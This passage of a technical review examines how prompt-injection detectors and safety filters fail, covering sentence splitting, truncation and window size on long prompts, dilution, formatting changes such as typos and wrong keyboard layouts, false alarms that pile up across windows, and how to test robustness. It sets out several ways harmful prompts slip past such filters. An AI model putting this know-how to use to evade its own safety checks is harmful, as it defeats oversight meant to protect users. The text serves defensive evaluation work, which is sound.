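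*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a detector that is vulnerable to this error, built as a simple baseline to compare with a language model. It analyses the grammar of each sentence and counts commands, which it recognises mainly by a main verb without a subject. It labels any text with more than one command a prompt injection. The safety notice contains two, "do" and "disable", so the detector would probably flag it. If a colon replaced the first full stop, the detector might treat the notice as one sentence with one main verb and let it pass.

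Splitting text finely can also cause false negatives. If a prompt is harmful only because of how its parts combine, no single fragment scores high enough to be flagged. The amount of context a filter needs depends on its task. Guardrails AI (2024) suggests that one sentence is enough to find personal information, but that a politeness check may need more to handle sarcasm.

### Too few pieces

When a splitter misses boundaries, the classifier gives one score to a block of several sentences. A short instruction to ignore earlier rules can be harder to detect in that block than it would be on its own. This is a plausible reason for Protect AI's claim that sentence mode improves accuracy.

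A merged block can also be too long for the classifier. Suppose someone pastes 60 chat messages of 12 tokens each, without punctuation, and the splitter returns them as one sentence of 720 tokens. A classifier that truncates its input at 512 tokens would never score the last 200 or so. The filter therefore needs a length limit and a second rule that cuts any longer "sentence" into fixed-length windows. The developer may not notice the problem, because a filter that works by sentence seems not to need a length limit.

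For prompt injections, missing a sentence boundary is probably worse than adding a false one if the filter truncates text, because part of the prompt can go unscored. If the filter splits long blocks into windows instead, it is less clear which error is worse, because extra boundaries slow the filter, remove context and raise the risk of false alarms.

### Do run-on sentences defeat filters?

In August 2025, press reports claimed that long sentences without punctuation get past the guardrails of language models. The heise article *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely* attributed the effect to the missing punctuation, without which a model supposedly processes the entire prompt before its safeguards react. Readers could easily conclude that a filter had failed to find the end of a sentence.

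The research behind the reports, *Logit-Gap Steering* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is about the target model's own tendency to refuse. Unit 42 found that safety training makes a harmful answer less likely without ruling it out, and that suitable text could still produce one in more than 75% of attempts with one open OpenAI model. The research involves no separate filter and no program that splits the prompt into sentences. Unit 42 recommends adding external content filters because the model's own training is not enough.

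heise's explanation is also odd in itself, since a language model takes in the whole prompt before it answers, whatever the punctuation. Run-on sentences might still weaken a filter that scores text by sentence, for the reasons given above, but Unit 42's result is no evidence of that.

No published study appears to have changed only the sentence splitter of a safety filter and measured the effect on false negatives and false positives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares many prompt injection detectors, but it runs each one with the segmentation that its developer recommends, so the results can't separate the splitter's effect from the classifier's. Researchers have found that splitters often make errors on unpunctuated text, but it is unknown how many of those errors change a filter's verdict.

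## What happens when a prompt is longer than the filter can read at once?

Many filters divide a prompt by token count rather than by sentence. A filter can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its window (512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2), and many documents are longer than that. The filter can score one window and ignore the rest (truncation), split the prompt into separate chunks and score each, or score a series of overlapping windows. The last two methods produce several scores, and the filter usually acts on the highest.

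### What truncation misses

Truncation takes the least compute of these methods because it needs only one pass. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open input filter from Astroware AI, rejects it for long prompts. In a long conversation, cutting the start removes the earlier context and cutting the end removes the latest message, and an attacker can exploit either gap.

How much truncation matters depends on where the evidence is. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a filter with a component that reads only the first 256 tokens. In one task, the filter had to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage, and the passage came before the question and the answer. In every input longer than 1,000 tokens, the cut removed both the question and the answer. (The component did little better than chance on short inputs too, so truncation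 wasn't its only weakness.)

The same component still worked fairly well on long harmful prompts, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.76 in two tests, because the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt. Truncation does more damage when the harmful content is in one place, such as a single instruction planted in a long document.

### Separate chunks and overlapping windows

A filter that reads six words at a time can't read the message "Please bring the signed form to room twelve before noon on Tuesday" all at once. (Real filters count tokens, but words keep the example simple.) If the filter splits the message into separate chunks, the split falls after "to", so neither chunk contains "to room twelve". If it instead moves its window forward three words at a time, it also scores "signed form to room twelve before", which contains the whole phrase.

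The number of windows follows from the length of the prompt, $n$, the length of the window, $w$, and the stride, $s$, which is at most $w$. The first window ends at token $w$, and each later one ends $s$ tokens further on, so window number $k$ ends at $w + (k-1)s$. The filter has covered the prompt when this reaches $n$. For a prompt longer than one window, the smallest sufficient number is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n - w}{s} \right\rceil + 1$$

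where the brackets mean rounding up. Separate chunks are the case $s = w$.

Overlap also guarantees that passages up to a certain length stay whole. For any passage, some window starts either at its first token or at most $s - 1$ tokens earlier. (Near the end of the prompt, the last window may start earlier still, but it covers everything that remains.) In the worst case, $s - 1$ tokens of the window go to earlier text, which leaves $w - s + 1$ for the passage. Any passage of up to

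$$w - s + 1$$

tokens therefore falls whole inside some window. In the example, the guarantee is four words. One window contains all of "form to room twelve", but no window contains all five words of "the signed form to room".

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a 10,000-token prompt, a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048. The first pass leaves 5,904 tokens unread. Each later pass covers up to 2,048 new tokens, so the filter needs three more passes (5,904 / 2,048 ≈ 2.9, rounded up), or four in total. The table compares this with other ways of processing the same prompt.

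| Method | Stride | Passes | Longest passage certain to stay whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | none | 1 | No guarantee after token 4,096 |
| Separate chunks | 4,096 | 3 | 1 token |
| Windows that overlap by half | 2,048 | 4 | 2,049 tokens |
| Windows that overlap by three quarters | 1,024 | 7 | 3,073 tokens |

If a filter splits a long prompt into chunks that don't overlap, a cut can fall between any two tokens, so no passage longer than one token is guaranteed to stay whole. Most short passages will still fit inside one chunk. With 512-token chunks, a 50-token instruction placed at random would be split about 10% of the time.

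Formatting can determine which passages are split. If someone adds a 20-token greeting to the top of an email, every later cut moves by 20 tokens relative to the text, and a passage that was whole may now be split between two chunks. Extra symbols and unusual spellings have the same effect when they add tokens. With overlapping windows, a passage no longer than the overlap always appears whole in at least one window, wherever the cuts fall. The filter's score can still change, because the text around the passage in that window is different.

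### The cost in delay

In the *HaloGuard* example, the filter processes about 16,000 tokens to cover a 10,000-token prompt. Filters with smaller windows need many more passes. A 512-token filter with a stride of 256 needs 39 passes for the same prompt, which would take 3.6 seconds if run one after another at Prompt Guard 2's speed of 92 milliseconds per window. Scoring the windows in parallel, as Meta recommends, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

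*HaloGuard 1.0* recommends overlapping windows mainly for asynchronous monitoring, in which the target model doesn't wait for the filter's result. The live check scores only one window. Asynchronous monitoring helps a company discover abuse, but by then the target model may already have answered the prompt.

The four-pass example is a calculation, and the paper's main results include no separate figures for long inputs. The developers trained the filter on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, less than a third of the window in the example, so its accuracy on a full window is uncertain.

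### How false alarms add up

Suppose each window of a harmless prompt wrongly fires with probability $p$. If the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ windows fires is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the false positive rate is 3.9% with four windows and 33.1% with 40. A 512-token filter with half-overlapping windows needs 40 windows to read a document of about 10,400 tokens, so by this formula it would block about one in three harmless documents of that length.

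The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks. If a harmless prompt were read in four windows and errors in each were independent, the chance of it being flagged would rise to 16%. Many of the benchmark prompts were chosen to test safety filters, so the rate for ordinary office documents may be lower. For harmless prompts in Indian languages, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate of 68.5%, at which the filter would block nearly every long document in those languages.

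Neighbouring windows share text, and all the windows of one document tend to share a topic, style and language, so their false alarms are not independent. A manual on computer security, for example, may trigger the filter on many pages. Because false alarms cluster in fewer documents, the filter blocks a smaller share of documents than the formula predicts. If each of 40 windows has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the share of documents blocked can range from 1%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 40%, if they never do. But the filter will keep blocking the same people, such as security staff who work with those manuals.

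The 1% figure may also be wrong for windows. Developers often measure it on complete prompts, but a window from the middle of a document can start mid-sentence.

A developer can compensate by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss more attacks. To keep the false-positive rate for a whole document at 1% with 40 independent windows, the filter must flag no more than 0.025% of harmless windows, or one in 4,000.

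### What changes with the size of the pieces

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The benchmark covers four tasks that companies and institutions already give to language models: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. For each task, they generated 100 documents with GPT-5 and added real ones, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. They planted instructions that served an attacker, such as a request for a high rating, and tested nine detectors on documents with and without them.

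The table shows results for five of the detectors on whole synthetic documents, averaged over the four tasks. The last three are research detectors that use a language model.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 1% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 71% | 1% |
| PIShield | 0% | 44% |
| Attention Tracker | 36% | 11% |
| DataSentinel | 83% | 4% |

The other four were useless on these documents, since two flagged all of them and two flagged none. Results on the real documents were similar, with Prompt Guard 2 flagging 66% of the harmless ones. The margin of error for each single-task rate is up to about 10 percentage points, which is too small to affect these conclusions.

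Prompt Guard 2 did far better in Meta's test, where it caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The comparison is rough because Meta chose the threshold to produce that false positive rate, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they ran a 512-token filter on whole documents. All the detection results come from one type of planted instruction. Still, a company that relied on Meta's figure could find that the filter performs much worse on long documents.

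Liu and colleagues also tested splitting each document into segments of equal length and counting the document as malicious if the detector flagged any segment. Most detectors missed more attacks with larger segments and raised more false alarms with smaller ones. No detector balanced the two errors well at any segment size. The researchers don't report adjusting the threshold for each size, which might have improved the results somewhat.

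False alarms rise at least partly because there are more segments, as in the formula above. The filter probably misses attacks in larger segments because the planted instruction makes up too little of the text to raise the segment's score much. Split instructions don't explain these misses, because a larger segment is less likely to cut an instruction in two.

### When the evidence is spread out

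Small windows work best when the evidence is close together. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that overlapping windows can catch an attack contained in one passage but miss one whose parts are spread across a long prompt. Reducing the stride doesn't solve this, because each window still contains at most $w$ tokens.

The same problem occurs in harmless documents. A contract may define "the Event" as the summer party on page 2 and cancel "the Event" on page 40. A program that scores each page separately can't link the cancellation to the party, but a target model that receives the whole contract can.

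Zhou and colleagues tested small classifiers, including Prompt Guard 2 and a model from IBM with 125 million parameters, so their results may not apply to larger filters. They also show the target models' responses only for selected prompts, and several of these responses are vague or ask the user for more detail. The study therefore gives good evidence that the filters missed such prompts, but much weaker evidence that the prompts would have worked on the target models.

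The paper proposes several defences. A developer could train the filter on examples of such prompts, although this may cause more false alarms on long harmless text. The application could restrict the target model to text that the filter has inspected, or the filter could combine evidence from several windows. Zhou and colleagues tried only this last defence, using a new aggregation rule.

Their rule adds up weak signals from neighbouring windows. If window $i$ has the risk score $r_i$ and $\theta$ is a background level, the excess risk of that window is

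$$e_i = \max(0,\; r_i - \theta)$$

The filter blocks a prompt if two or more consecutive windows all score above $\theta$ and their excess risk, the total amount by which they exceed $\theta$, is at least 0.5. The researchers set $\theta$ at 0.1093, the 99th percentile of scores from 2,000 harmless prompts. In one attack that Prompt Guard 2 had missed, three consecutive windows scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all below the usual threshold of 0.5. Their excess risk totals 0.628, so the new rule blocks the prompt.

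One attack is too few to estimate how often the rule would help. The rule could also cause new false alarms, because the total excess risk grows with the length of the run. If ten consecutive pages of a harmless security manual each scored 0.17, their excess risk would total 0.61 and the filter would block the manual, even though no page scored close to 0.5. The test case used separate chunks. With overlapping windows, a single odd passage can raise two neighbouring scores, which weakens the requirement for two windows in a row.

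### Would a longer window help?

A filter with a longer window could score more of the prompt at once, which should help when the evidence is spread out. But filters become less accurate as the text gets longer. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful samples in neutral text from Wikipedia and tested 15 filters, counting two settings of the same model as separate filters. Between the shortest inputs, of about 250 words, and the longest, of about 32,000, the share of harmful samples that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The decline varied widely:

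| Filter | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Detection fell on longer inputs mainly because of dilution, meaning the harmful part made up a smaller share of the text. To separate this from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample. Detection then fell by only 18 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points when harmless text surrounded the sample. In six filters they examined more closely, the share of the model's attention on the harmful passage was three to five times smaller in the longest inputs.

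Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with planted instructions when they kept the attack and the scientific paper the same and varied only how much of the paper the system received. PromptLocate, a defence designed to find and remove the planted instruction, let 13% of attacks succeed when the input was the abstract and 45% when it was the full paper. For a version of Llama that Meta had trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 78%. A developer therefore can't assume that the target model will resist whatever a filter misses in a long document.

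A longer window is still useful for prompts of a few thousand words, because several of the filters in the table lost little accuracy at that length. But those filters have billions of parameters, so each pass takes far more compute than one with Prompt Guard 2.

Dividing a long prompt into chunks can help even a filter that could read it all at once. Chen and colleagues report that chunking, with settings chosen by length, improved the average result of six filters by 22% across five benchmarks. A harmful passage of 100 words makes up 0.3% of a 32,000-word document but 20% of a 500-word chunk. Chunking makes detection harder when the evidence is spread out, because each chunk then contains only part of it. A developer could score the prompt with both short and long windows, but this would add delay and false alarms, and none of these studies tested the combination.

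### A second pass

The filter could also score a summary of the whole prompt after scoring the windows. A summary is short enough for a small filter and can bring together points from distant pages. But *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that summarising can drop details that matter for safety. For example, a sentence that looks unimportant in a 40-page contract is likely to be left out.

The model that writes the summary also reads the untrusted text. In Liu and colleagues' email task, planted instructions got an attacker's link into GPT-4.1's summary 68% of the time. Newer models were also vulnerable, and attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded 61% of the time on average across all four tasks. An attacker who can put a link into a summary may also be able to keep something out of it, though the benchmark didn't test this.

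A second pass over the full text avoids the loss of detail but needs a filter with a long window, so dilution becomes a problem again. To limit the extra computation, a developer could send the larger filter only the prompts that a small filter scores as doubtful. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests dividing the work this way between its two models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. However, a prompt would never reach the larger filter if the small one found no suspicious window in it.

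Zhou and colleagues suggest joining only the suspicious fragments and scanning them again. They didn't test this, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues gives it some support. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when Chen's team kept only the harmful passage, but fell to 24.0% when they instead kept the same amount of random surrounding text, so shortening the input was not enough by itself. Chen's team knew which passage was harmful, whereas a filter would have to find the right fragments from weak scores.

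### Length limits

A length limit is the simplest way to ensure the filter and the target model process the same amount of text. If the application rejects any prompt longer than the filter's window, no evidence can be spread over several windows. The limit needs no training and adds no delay.

Limiting prompts to the length the filter can read at once prevents users from submitting long documents. A limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, may be enough for a customer service form, but it would make a program that reviews contracts or scientific papers useless. The limit must also cover everything the application adds from earlier messages, web pages and files. Otherwise, several short prompts can add up to a conversation too long for the filter to read at once.

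### Carrying information between windows

A filter can also keep some memory of earlier text as it moves through the prompt. Ronchetti tested a version of this with kNNGuard, a filter that needs no training of its own. A language model reads the prompt, and kNNGuard compares the model's internal state at the last token with its states for 50 allowed and 50 rejected example prompts. The most similar examples determine the score.

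On harmful prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, this method reached an average AUC of only 0.554 with two models, barely better than guessing. Using longer example prompts for comparison raised it to 0.722. Ronchetti then scored the model's state at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the AUC to 0.828. In this type of model, the state at any token depends on all the text before it, so later scores can reflect earlier text. The model processes the prompt only once, but it has about 4 billion parameters and needs far more computation per token than a small classifier.

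This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the filter would recognise evidence spread over many pages. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, and the component that read only the first 256 tokens already reached an average AUC of 0.78. The improvement may also come from scoring more positions rather than the memory of earlier text. Ronchetti tested harmful content and unsupported answers, not prompt injections, and reports no false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

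## How should robustness to formatting be measured?

The simplest way to test a filter's robustness is to score a prompt in its original form and again with different formatting. Both versions have the same content, so they should get the same verdict. The test needs both harmful and harmless prompts, because a change in formatting can make the filter miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones.

### Comparing two versions of one prompt

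*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) describes a careful test of this kind. The eleven guards it tested check an agent's actions rather than a user's prompts, but the method works for both. A program rewrote each action, such as a hotel booking, from a structured record into a shell command (a text instruction to a computer). It then converted the command back and compared the result with the original record to make sure both described the same action.

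A large model that runs as an online service can return different results for the same input, so some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to formatting. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore included placebos, one of which only added a space at the end of the action. On one benchmark, this space changed 4.1% of the verdicts of Llama 4 Maverick, a general language model. The researchers attributed changes in verdicts to formatting only to the extent that they exceeded the placebo's rate.

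The table shows how the shell commands affected TS-Guard, a guard trained on structured records. The approximate numbers follow from the published error rates.

| Actions | Pairs | Newly blocked | Newly allowed | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 868 | 196 | about 12 | 7.8% | 29% |
| Harmful | 352 | about 26 | 3 | 88% | about 95% |

The change made TS-Guard catch more harmful actions but also block almost four times as many harmless ones, so a test with only harmful actions would have made it look like an improvement. False positive rates also rose by 27 to 47 percentage points for three of the other four specialised guards, while the fifth guard barely changed.

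Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a filter newly blocks $b$ of $n$ prompts and newly allows $c$, the share it blocks changes by

$$\frac{b - c}{n}$$

When the actions were written as shell commands, Llama 4 Maverick missed nine harmful ones it had caught before and caught about 15 it had missed. Its miss rate fell, but an attacker could still have used the shell version to get those nine past it. A report should therefore give $b$ and $c$ separately.

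### Does the target model still understand the text?

As with the flipped verdicts in TokenBreak, a miss matters only if the target model can still follow the altered prompt. For each harmful prompt $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the filter misses the altered version and 0 otherwise, and let $u_i$ be 1 if the target model understands that version. The share of harmful prompts that get through with their meaning intact is

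$$E = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i u_i$$

The tester has to check both conditions on the same prompts. Suppose a filter misses 40 of 100 altered prompts and the target model understands 70 of them. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 28 prompts that meet both conditions, but the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 40. If the filter mostly misses badly garbled text that the target can't understand either, multiplying overstates the risk.

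David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Latent Undertow* on a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state instead of the text. About three ordinary typing errors per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or using the wrong punctuation mark, cut the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%. For both figures, they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. A deployed filter keeps the same threshold for all text, so testers should also report results at that fixed threshold, as Shill and Nandi did for their nine AI-text detectors.

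To check comprehension, David and colleagues gave three language models 100 prompts in their original form and with two levels of typing errors. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the responses and judged that in 94.6% of 594 pairs, the model had understood the altered prompt as the same request. For example, when given a question about the capital of France with "France" mistyped, Llama 3.1 pointed out the error and still answered "Paris".

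The responses themselves were equivalent in only 76.6% of pairs. The figure was between 82% and 96% with a few errors, depending on the model and the type of prompt, and between 50% and 76% with an error in every second word. Testers should therefore report comprehension and response separately. If the target model understands a harmful request but refuses it, the filter has still failed, even though the target's own safety training prevented a harmful response.

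Formatting can also affect whether a safety-trained model refuses. In 27 of the 294 pairs with harmful prompts, the altered version changed whether the model refused, and in 15 of those it went from refusing to complying. David and colleagues don't report how often the same prompt both escaped the probe and kept its meaning, so their results don't give a value for $E$. A language model used to judge responses can also make mistakes, so people should check a sample of its judgements.

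### HiveTraceGuard-Pro: results for each kind of change

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) give both error rates for eight kinds of change in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their filter is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that labels a prompt or a response "safe" or "unsafe". They trained it on 464,092 examples, about 60% in Russian and 40% in English. Where possible, they paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology.

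The training data includes 38,729 examples that the researchers altered in eight ways, for instance with random capitals, extra symbols or the wrong keyboard layout. They altered both harmful and harmless examples. If only the harmful ones had odd formatting, the filter could learn to treat odd formatting as a sign of harm.

The main test started from 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests in Russian and included eight altered versions of nearly every one. Five of the eight kinds of change also occur in the training data.

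| Change | In training | Harmless blocked | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same requests | – | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lowercase | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
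| Informal rewrite | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Oblakov and colleagues' table of changes gives a false positive rate of 1.6% for unaltered text. That figure comes from 4,234 harmless requests, most of which have no altered version. The fair baseline is 5.3%, the rate on the 450 requests they altered, measured before alteration. Against that baseline, the wrong keyboard layout made false alarms about five times as common, rather than the sixteen times implied by the 1.6% figure.

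These false alarms affect people who type carelessly. Someone who forgets to switch from an English to a Russian keyboard types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"). Of 1,000 harmless requests typed this way, the filter would block about 262, compared with 53 if they were typed correctly. With Caps Lock on, it would block 173. The filter blocked slightly fewer requests when they were entirely in lowercase than in their original form. It is unknown how often people make each of these mistakes, so the table doesn't give the false positive rate for real traffic.

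An informal style is probably much more common than random capitals. It doubled the share of harmless requests that the filter blocked and caused by far the most misses. But unlike the other changes, an informal rewrite replaces words, so these results partly measure how the filter handles different wording.

Converting every prompt to lowercase would remove the effect of capitals. In this test, all three versions that differ only in capitals would then have 3.3% false alarms and 4.6% misses. HiveTraceGuard-Pro does not convert prompts to lowercase. Doing so would also erase differences such as the one between "US" and "us".

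### The limits of training on altered text

Training on altered text helped, but the filter learned the particular changes in its training data. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, although its training data included that change. The program that altered the training data had converted five Russian letters to punctuation marks, while the program for the test left those letters as they were. After the researchers made the two programs match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They changed several things between versions, so fixing the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a tester should include at least one change that the developer did not train on.

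The researchers also found that fewer misses usually meant more false alarms. The version just before the released one missed only 6.1% of harmful requests in the wrong layout but blocked 35.8% of harmless ones. None of six later attempts to improve the training reduced both error rates on altered text. All these versions were the same size, so it is unclear whether a larger model would do better.

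The researchers tested only unaltered English text, so the paper does not show how the filter handles badly formatted English, even though two fifths of its training data is in English. On 1,964 English requests from the public Aegis-2.0 collection, the filter blocked 15.9% of the harmless ones and missed 20.6% of the harmful ones. Both rates are higher than for unaltered Russian, although the collections also differ in content. The researchers also did not check whether a target model understands the altered Russian requests.

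### What a lower threshold costs

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the blocking threshold. Its filter converts a prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier uses this list to estimate the probability of harm. By default, the filter blocks a prompt if that probability is at least 0.25. In a test on 60 restructured harmful prompts, it blocked none at this threshold and all of them at 0.03.

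Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold of 0.03 produced no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts, because the highest score was 0.027. But their other figures contradict this. They give the same classifier a precision of 95.2% at the default threshold, so about one in twenty of the prompts it blocked was harmless. On their main test set, that would be about 120 of the 2,000 harmless prompts. These all scored at least 0.25, so the filter would also block them at 0.03, and its false positive rate would be at least 6%.

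The attack scores are also inconsistent with the reported 100% recall. The paper reports that most of them fall between 0.019 and 0.023, which is too low for the filter to block at a threshold of 0.03. The actual false positive rate at the lower threshold is therefore unknown, and the reported recall is no reason to adopt that threshold.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts with the restructured form, and their harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. A teacher who explains the purpose of a question at length might write a prompt in a similar form, and the filter might block it at the lower threshold of 0.03. The researchers also picked that threshold using the same 60 attacks on which they report its recall. A developer should choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure both error rates on another.

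### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test uses the same altered prompts for every filter, but an attacker can try something else after each failure. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six protection systems in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* and reported evasion rates of up to 100%.

The results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro show why an average is misleading here. Across the eight kinds of change, the filter missed 12.3% of altered harmful requests. But an attacker needs only one version of a request to get through. If $m_j$ is the miss rate for change $j$ and the misses are independent, the chance that the filter misses at least one version is

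$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{8} (1 - m_j)$$

With the rates in the table, this comes to 66%. The misses are probably not independent, because some requests are harder to recognise than others in any format, but the figure can't be lower than about 31%, the miss rate for informal rewrites alone. A tester with paired data can count these requests directly and report the share that the filter catches in every version.

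An adaptive test is more demanding because the testers see how the filter responds and change their prompts accordingly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found all 12 defences it examined vulnerable. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks on some defences rarely succeeded in fixed tests but succeeded up to 50% of the time in adaptive ones. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the fixed tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable. A fair comparison would use the same cases for both.

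Developers adapt to a fixed test too when they use its results to choose between versions of a filter. Oblakov and colleagues therefore set aside 156 Russian requests, nearly all of them attempts at jailbreaks or prompt injection, and used them only once, after finishing the filter. It missed 9.0% of them. On an older Russian set of prompt injections, at least 27.1% of which overlapped with the training data, it missed only 0.1%. The two sets contain different attacks, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference, but 9.0% is the more believable figure for new prompts.

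*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly compares a filter's accuracy on published prompts with its accuracy on newly written ones. Much higher accuracy on the published prompts suggests that the filter may have learned them in training.

Even an adaptive test can't prove that a filter is safe, because other testers might find an attack that the first ones missed. The result depends on how many attempts the testers make and whether they can see the filter's scores or only its verdicts, so a report should state both. Oblakov and colleagues ran no adaptive tests, although anyone can download their filter and study it.

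### How many prompts are enough?

A small test can miss a serious weakness by chance. If a filter makes an error on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent prompts, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its true error rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, this is a 95% interval. A recall of 100% on the 60 restructured prompts that Ahmed and colleagues used is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6%. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the interval for the false-alarm rate in the wrong keyboard layout is 22% to 30%, well above the baseline. Its miss rates for the wrong layout and for random capitals, 12.5% and 13.6%, are too close to say which change causes more misses.

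Paired data allows a more precise estimate of the change itself, since prompts that get the same verdict twice add no uncertainty about its direction. The standard error of the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For TS-Guard's harmless actions, $b$ is 196, $c$ is about 12 and $n$ is 868. The false positive rate therefore rose by 21.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.3 to 24.1. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report a slightly wider interval, from 17.7 to 24.2, because some actions came from the same agent run and were not independent.

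The same caution applies to several versions of one prompt. Eight versions each of 450 requests give 3,600 verdicts, but these come from only 450 different requests. Treating all 3,600 as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

### What to report

A useful report on a filter's robustness to formatting includes:

1. The detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, with the share of all harmful prompts that the filter still detects after each change.
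2. Separate results for each kind of change, with a note of which ones the developer used in training.
3. The false negative and false positive rates on the same prompts before and after each change, at the threshold that the filter will use in practice.
4. Separate results for each language, including altered text in that language.
5. Results for several prompt lengths, since in LongPIBench Prompt Guard 2 flagged most of the long harmless documents.
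6. The share of altered prompts that the target model understands, and the share that both escape the filter and keep their meaning.
7. The number of different prompts behind each rate, with a 95% interval.

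## How should a filter be built so that formatting does not change its verdict?

The most direct way to reduce the segmentation mismatch between a filter and its target model is to build the filter on values the target model already computes.

### Using the target model's own activations

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, encode the model's interpretation of the text up to that point. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

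$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A probe has no tokeniser of its own, so it can't divide the text differently from the target model. It also adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

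Their system protects the Claude models of the company Anthropic against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange, both the prompt and the answer as the model writes it. It averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token is unlikely to set it off. If the result exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

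$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe scores an exchange at 2.0 and the classifier scores it at −3.0, the combined score is −0.25. With a blocking threshold of 0, the exchange would pass because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive score.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as a single larger classifier that checks every exchange. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of these filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The new system uses 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor, so it would add less than 1% to that cost if both figures have the same baseline.

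The improvement in false alarms is less clear. Anthropic gives a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version, which suggests a drop of almost seven eighths. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the earlier design themselves and found 0.073%. Two intermediate designs without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final system. The main gain from the probe was therefore lower cost. (All these rates include requests that the system was right to refuse, so the share of traffic it wrongly refused is lower still.)

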